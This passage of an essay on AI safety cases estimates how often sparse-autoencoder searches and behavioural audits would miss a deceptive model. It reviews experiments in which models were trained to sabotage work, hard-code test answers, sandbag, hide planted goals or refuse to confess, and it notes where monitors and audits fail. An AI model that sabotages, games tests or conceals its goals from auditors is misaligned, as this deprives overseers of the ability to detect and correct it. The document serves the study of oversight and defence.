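If false alarms are already rare, reducing them further hardly helps. Even with none, the feature search would leave a risk of about 3 per cent. Reducing the risk to 0.5 per cent would require a sensitivity of about 91 per cent. If the search has four equally reliable steps, each would have to succeed almost 98 per cent of the time.

Monitoring more conversations gives the latent more chances to fire and cross the threshold, but it cannot add a latent that the dictionary lacks or correct a wrong label. If failures to fire or cross the threshold were independent between conversations, monitoring three deceptive conversations would raise the sensitivity from 0.40 to 0.66. No number of conversations could raise it above 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). Absorption could lower this limit further, because the misses it causes are systematic.

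### Searching a second dictionary

A second dictionary with the same error rates would help if its misses were independent of the first one's:

(0.05 × 0.60²) / (0.05 × 0.60² + 0.95 × 0.98²) ≈ 0.019

The risk would then fall to about 1.9 per cent. If both dictionaries missed exactly the same cases, a second search that found nothing would leave the risk at roughly 3.1 per cent.

Searches with two SAEs trained from different seeds are probably only partly independent. Each SAE may learn latents that the other lacks, but absorption and gaps in the training text can make both miss the same features, and researchers often use the same automatic labeller for both.

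The sabotage audits give a rough idea of how much shared difficulty can reduce the benefit of a second search. Shenoy and colleagues scored how well auditors identified each method of sabotage, with half credit for a partial answer. A single audit averaged 21.9 per cent, and the better of two averaged 33.9 per cent. If the misses had been independent, the better of two would have averaged about 39 per cent. Some methods were hard for everyone, and 16 of the 33 were missed by every human auditor. If a second dictionary fell short of independence by the same proportion, the risk in the example would be about 2.3 per cent. This figure is only a guide to scale, because the proportion comes from auditors rather than dictionaries.

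Two searches of different kinds may be less likely to miss the same things than two of the same kind. In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, working as an auditor, fully identified two methods of sabotage that no human had even partly identified. A safety team that has already searched two or three SAEs may therefore gain more from a probe or a verbalizer than from another SAE.

### Measuring misses on models with planted faults

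Researchers can estimate the reliability of the whole search process by experiment instead of guessing the probability of each step. They can train models with known faults, mix them with clean models, and have a team search them all without knowing which are faulty. The share of faulty models that the team detects is an estimate of the process's sensitivity, and the share of clean models that it flags is an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

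Anthropic tried a small version of this. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five models in simulated scenarios. A human auditor then had two hours to read the results, and classified all five models correctly.

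This test covered a whole audit based on the models' behaviour, so it does not measure how well a search for features works. The three saboteurs did not try to hide, yet the automated agent exposed only one by itself. Its summaries of single transcripts usually flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost that evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most concerning scores.

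Three detections in three trials is also a small sample. If the true detection rate is p, the probability of three successes is p³. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.37, the lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. An audit that catches little more than a third of saboteurs could therefore produce this result by luck. The two benign models provide even less evidence about false alarms, ruling out only rates above about 78 per cent. To support a detection rate of at least 90 per cent, the audit would need 29 detections in 29 independent trials, using the kind of saboteur that developers worry about.

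*AuditBench* comes closer to testing feature searches because it compares tools on the same models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

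With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case, where models trained on documents about their own behaviour had learned to criticise AI regulation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs without the SAE and in eight with it, because it got ideas for questions from latents about AI governance. However, two tools that did not use the model's activations each succeeded in 15 runs.

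A search can fail even when a relevant latent exists, has a good label and fires strongly, because the investigator must also draw the right conclusion from it. In another case, a group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The SAE showed relevant latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. If we add the investigator's conclusion to the chain of probabilities as a step that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the sensitivity in the example falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

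The way researchers plant a fault also affects the result. The investigator's average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On models given the stronger training against confession, tools that read activations did slightly worse on average than chat alone. A single sensitivity figure would hide these differences, and nobody knows which group most resembles a model that has developed its own hidden goals. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than such a model would be.

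Counting all 56 models as separate trials would also exaggerate the evidence. A perfect score would give a lower bound on the detection rate of about 0.95 if all 56 models were independent, but only about 0.81 if there were just 14 independent behaviours. Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Clean models can be hard to recognise when someone has designed them to look suspicious. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team gave some benign models odd habits such as double negatives. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could train the models themselves. Deception probes flagged one real sandbagger, but they also responded to the odd habits. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice round, and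 one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### What a defensible claim states

A developer who reports a negative result should describe the search precisely enough for others to judge what it could have missed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends stating what share of the behaviours, features or computations the analysis covered, and which tools the researchers used. They should write, for example, that they found no deception circuit within the 10% of the model's connections that scored highest for influence, rather than that "no deception circuit exists".

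The survey illustrates the danger with a hypothetical analysis that covers 30 per cent of a model's computations. A deception circuit could lie entirely in the other 70 per cent. In a second example, a safety team checks the 1,000 latents whose descriptions seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and declares the model safer. But an unchecked latent with a harmless description may contribute to deception.

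For a feature search, a defensible claim would include at least the following details. The values are invented:

- Layers: 20 and 40 out of 60, at every position in the text.
- Dictionaries: about 4 million live latents each, explaining 85 per cent of the variance on text like that in the search.
- Seeds: three for each layer, with the share of matching latents broken down by how often they fire.
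- Coverage: 200,000 internal coding sessions, and 41 latents that the team selected for 30 named concepts before looking at the results.
- Tested sensitivity: 18 detections among 40 models with planted faults, and one false alarm among 50 clean models.

The last item changes the reported result from "No deception latent fired" to "a search that detects about 45 per cent of planted faults detected nothing". With 40 trials, the 95 per cent lower bound on that detection rate is just over 30 per cent, and the rate applies only to faults like those in the test. The search did not cover customer conversations, so the result does not apply to them.

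*Understanding AI from the Inside* also proposes judging interpretability results on five points: whether the method's scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it is stable, whether the identified parts are causally responsible, and whether people can use it. It asks researchers to report the shares of dead and duplicate latents as well. These measures would make a dictionary's quality easier to assess. But a dictionary could score well on all of them for common behaviour and still miss a rare danger, so they do not replace a test on planted faults.

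A negative result can also go out of date as the model changes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that developers are actively trying to give their models many of the skills whose absence a safety case relies on. Further training can likewise alter what a latent responds to, so a developer should state which version of the model the search examined and which changes would require a new search.

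### Counter-arguments and simplifications

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt a safety argument, such as a false assumption or unreliable evidence. The external reviewers looked for defeaters in Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind had argued that the model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its situation to cause such harm, and that it did not have enough of at least one.

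Besides checking the tests, the reviewers searched for cases of severe harm without stealth and found two clear ones. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. An AI model with access to similar systems might therefore cause great harm without exceptional stealth.

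The same objection applies to a safety case that relies on a deception latent staying inactive. A model could destroy important data through an honest mistake, and the latent would correctly remain inactive. Even a perfect search for deception would not address that risk, so the case must state which harms require deception and give other evidence about the rest.

The reviewers also asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the reasoning behind the Bayes calculation. They found this valuable for examining the evidence from several angles, but did not find the outputs directly useful. The same caution applies to the 3.1 per cent figure. The calculation is most useful for finding the weakest step and seeing how much improving it would help.

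A team that finds a defeater needs to keep track of it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for this, based on their review of 46 papers. For a feature search, one card might record that the general deception latent misses deception in code. It would also include who discovered this and how, which model and SAE it affects, why it matters, what the team has done about it, how much risk remains, and which events should reopen the question, such as a new round of fine-tuning. Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two case studies of systems that combine software with physical machinery, so the cards' value for AI safety cases is still untested.

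The person approving a model may have a complete set of documents and still not understand them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want decision-makers to demonstrate that they understand the documents, and to record what they do not understand and whether it matters. They also ask whether the simplifications in an argument are true enough for the decision.

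"The model represents deception along one direction" is a simplification. It may be accurate enough for a monitor that selects transcripts for people to read, because other safeguards remain if the monitor misses something. But it is too simple to support a claim that the model never deceives anyone, because deception along a second direction would make that claim false. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found that it improved the safety argument, but they have not yet tested whether it distinguishes decision-makers who understand the evidence from those who don't.

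### Evidence in combination

Defenders of feature searches can fairly reply that a safety case needs enough evidence in total, so no single piece has to show that a model is safe. A search that lowers the estimated risk from 5 per cent to 3.1 per cent still cuts it by more than a third.

Anthropic's experience supports this view. Bowman explains that the company had once planned to rely on three largely independent arguments: that the model could not cause a catastrophe, that it was not inclined to, and that safeguards would stop it. None was strong enough alone for current models. The team instead described nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe and defended a few dozen smaller claims relevant to them. It called the result a risk report because "safety case" suggests more rigour than AI safety has reached. Through this work, the team learned that an interpretability method it had not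 been prioritising could make part of the argument much stronger.

A modest feature search can add to the evidence from a behavioural audit. Suppose the audit detects 60 per cent of deceptive models and raises false alarms for 5 per cent of honest ones. A clean audit then lowers the risk that a model is deceptive from 5 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. If the feature search also finds nothing, and its misses are independent of the audit's, the risk falls to about 1.3 per cent.

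There is good reason to hope for such independence. Kaur notes that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it suspects a test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal. A search of the model's activations does not depend only on the model's behavior, so it might detect what the audits miss.

Evidence about how developers built the model can help even more, because it changes the estimate of risk before the search begins. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover the whole life of a system, including whether its training rewards deception. If such evidence justified starting at 1 per cent instead of 5, the same search finding nothing would leave a risk of about 0.6 per cent, and most of the drop from 5 per cent would come from the evidence about training.

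Combining evidence is therefore sound, but how much feature searches add depends on whether they catch models that behavioural tests miss. SAEs added little in AuditBench, but its models were not trained to behave well whenever they recognised a test. A more informative experiment would use saboteurs that do this, and compare audits with and without access to features. Treutlein and colleagues list saboteurs that can recognise a test among the next steps for their audits.
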